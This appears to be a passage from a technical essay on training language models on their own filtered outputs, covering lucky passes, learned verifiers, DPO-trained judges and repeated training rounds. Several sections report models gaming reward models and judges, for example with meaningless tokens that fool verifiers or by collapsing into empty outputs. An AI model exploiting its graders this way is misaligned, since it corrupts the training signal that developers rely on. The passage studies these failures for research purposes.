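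These tests are all best at catching lucky passes specific to one problem. A shortcut that passes on many problems is also consistent across them, so rewarding consistency could even reinforce it.

### Actions that succeed reliably

Another way to detect luck is to measure how often the same approach succeeds on the same question. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, did this with three copies of a language model that answered factual questions together. One copy received the question and passed it to the other two, one of which could search Wikipedia and the other medical abstracts. Each helper could search, answer confidently or mark its answer as uncertain. The group earned a reward for a correct final answer, minus a small penalty for each search.

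Eisenstein and colleagues sampled 32 attempts per question and grouped them by the sequence of actions that the copies took. They chose the sequence with the highest average reward and trained on the best attempt within it. Suppose 20 attempts guess and 3 of them are right, while 12 attempts search and 9 of them are right. Ordinary filtering would keep all 12 correct attempts, including the 3 lucky guesses. Ignoring the search cost, the average reward is 0.15 for guessing and 0.75 for searching, so under their rule they would train only on an attempt that searched.

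The original model searched almost every time. The trained models searched far less often and mostly matched or exceeded the original's accuracy on the datasets they had trained on. Accuracy stayed nearly constant after the first of three rounds. The main comparisons do not isolate the effect of the selection rule, so its share of the benefit is unknown.

The rule is unreliable when groups are small. If an action sequence occurs once and succeeds by luck, its average is perfect and the rule selects it. The same problem arises if we group the eight cookie solutions by whether they start by adding or by multiplying. The pass rate is one in two for those that add and two in six for those that multiply, so the rule would choose the adding group and train on the flawed solution. Setting a minimum group size or shrinking small groups' averages towards the overall pass rate would reduce this risk.

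### Learned verifiers as graded likelihoods

A learned verifier usually returns a score rather than a pass/fail result. If c(x, y) is a score between 0 and 1, the E-step can weight each output by p_θ(y|x) v(x, y) c(x, y). An output must then pass the answer check to count, and it counts in proportion to its score. Scores that average 0.9 over valid solutions and 0.3 over flawed positives give the same flawed share of 8% as the pass/fail check in the earlier example, but no output that passes the answer check has to be discarded.

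Giving doubtful outputs less weight can be better than dropping them. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments without trusted reference answers, in which the model's majority answer served as the reference and a tool helped check it. Only 25% to 39% of what the tool accepted was correct. Weighting the votes by its verdicts beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using the verdicts as a hard filter made results worse.

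A learned verifier can add information even if it is trained only on pass/fail verdicts. Suppose that adding two numbers instead of multiplying them gives a wrong answer on 95% of problems. A network that learns to predict the verdict from the text will score solutions with that mistake near 0.05, including the few that passed because another error cancelled it. It learns this from all the other problems on which the mistake failed. This may be why the reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers agreed better with annotators' judgements of steps than with its own training labels. A learned verifier would help less against guessing on true-or-false questions, because guesses pass half the time.

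Training such a verifier requires examples of failure, which STaR discards but *V-STaR* (2024) keeps. In each round, the generator trains on the correct solutions, while a separate verifier learns from both correct and incorrect ones using DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. The paper reports better results than STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning on mathematics and code, and finds DPO more effective for training verifiers than the approach of Cobbe and colleagues.

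*V-STaR* uses its verifier to choose among solutions at test time, but not to filter the generator's training data. Flawed positives therefore still enter that data, and the verifier is also trained on them as correct examples. Using the verifier's scores in the E-step would be a small change, similar to the reward-model filter of Uesato and colleagues.

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, show how much rejected outputs can contribute. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to read two responses, write a rationale and say which response was better. Before training, the model agreed with the AI-generated preference labels in the UltraFeedback dataset 67.75% of the time. Fine-tuning it only on rationales that reached the right verdict left agreement at 67.4%. Training it by DPO to prefer those rationales over ones that reached the wrong verdict raised agreement to 73.9%.

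Two-way choices make lucky rationales common, which could explain the difference. Suppose 36% of the rationales are sound and always right, and the other 64% are guesses that are right half the time. The model is then right 68% of the time, and 47% of the accepted rationales are guesses. Training only on accepted rationales reinforces both the sound ones and the lucky guesses. Training on the contrast between accepted and rejected rationales still treats each lucky guess as a good example, but it makes guessing less likely overall because all the rejected rationales are guesses. Mahan and colleagues did not inspect the rationales to check whether this had happened.

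### What stricter filtering costs

A learned verifier is most accurate on outputs like those in its training data, and the training loop keeps changing the outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that a step-scoring model trained in advance loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds. Models also learn to exploit such scores. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, rephrasing a trained model's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward. In another, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a step-scoring model as its reward fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K. A judge that gave pass/fail verdicts did no better in a third study, where 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

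Requiring outputs to pass the answer check as well limits this damage, because a wrong answer is then rejected even if it fools the judge. Fooling the judge can still raise the share of flawed solutions among outputs with right answers. If the flawed positives on the easy prompt came to pass the second check every time, while valid solutions still passed 90% of the time, the flawed share would be 22%, slightly higher than with no second check.

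Retraining the verifier on new outputs helps it keep up with them, but the new version can have new weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that researchers retrained on the meaningless tokens that had fooled them. This prevented all eight collapses those tokens had caused, but a new search found tokens that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Occasional trusted checks are also only a partial solution. When researchers alternated a faulty verifier with an exact one every ten steps, runs that would otherwise have stalled only slowed down. Preventing collapse required an exact check every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the text that triggered the fault.

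Stricter filters also shrink the training set for hard prompts, where it is already small. In the earlier example, the second check raised the hard prompt's chance of contributing nothing from 19% to 51%. The true loss may be larger, because judges tend to reject more valid solutions on hard problems. A trainer can compensate by drawing more samples, but the hard prompt needs more than twice as many per accepted output as it did without the second check.

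Training also reduces variety when a judge is less likely to pass valid solutions that use unusual methods. Suppose a model solves a problem by five valid methods equally often, and a judge passes four of them 95% of the time and the fifth 70% of the time. The judge passes 90% of valid solutions overall, but if its errors are random, the fifth method's share of the valid solutions falls from 20% to 5% in five rounds.

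Focusing on the worst prompts can take less effort than tightening the filter everywhere. For code, Gupta and Joshi report that auditing 16 samples per task predicts which test suites will reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives that the audit had attributed to weak tests.

### Restarting and limiting the number of rounds

Under exact refitting, flaws still build up when every M-step restarts from the pretrained model, because the latest model's samples reintroduce them. If training stops early, a restarted model stays closer to the pretrained one, which helps only if the pretrained model's reasoning had fewer of these flaws. The comparisons by Singh and colleagues and by Koh and colleagues measured accuracy, so they don't show how restarting affects the reasoning.

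Changing the data has a more predictable effect. Suppose a shortcut starts in 1% of outputs and passes 2.5 times as often as sound reasoning. The table shows its share under exact refitting when each M-step uses different data.

| Training data for each M-step | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes from the latest model | 2.5% | 14% | 50% | 100% |
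| Passes from all rounds so far, equally weighted | 2.5% | 6% | 10% | 100%, but very slowly |
| Half from the latest model, half from the original | 2.5% | 6% | 10% | 22% |
| Passes from the original model only | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

*V-STaR* pools correct solutions from all earlier rounds and adds its original fine-tuning data, which should protect it somewhat. But this slows every change, including the spread of sound habits that start out rare. A model that trains only on the original model's passing solutions stops improving after one round. Singh and colleagues measured a small performance loss of this kind on MATH when they replaced the later rounds with extra samples in the first round.

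Stopping early works against shortcuts that start out rare. The one in this example reaches 14% of outputs after three rounds. A shortcut that starts in half of all outputs reaches 94% by then, so limiting the rounds would come too late.

Mahan and colleagues' results suggest that no fixed number of rounds is right. They report three scores for each judge they trained by filtering, apparently from successive rounds. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the first round's rationales, accuracy on RewardBench, a test with unfamiliar kinds of comparison, fell from 77% to 69% and then 63%. Accuracy on comparisons like those in training fell by only one point, so a trainer tracking only that score would have missed most of the decline. When GPT-4 wrote the first rationales, RewardBench accuracy rose from 70% to 76% and then 78%.
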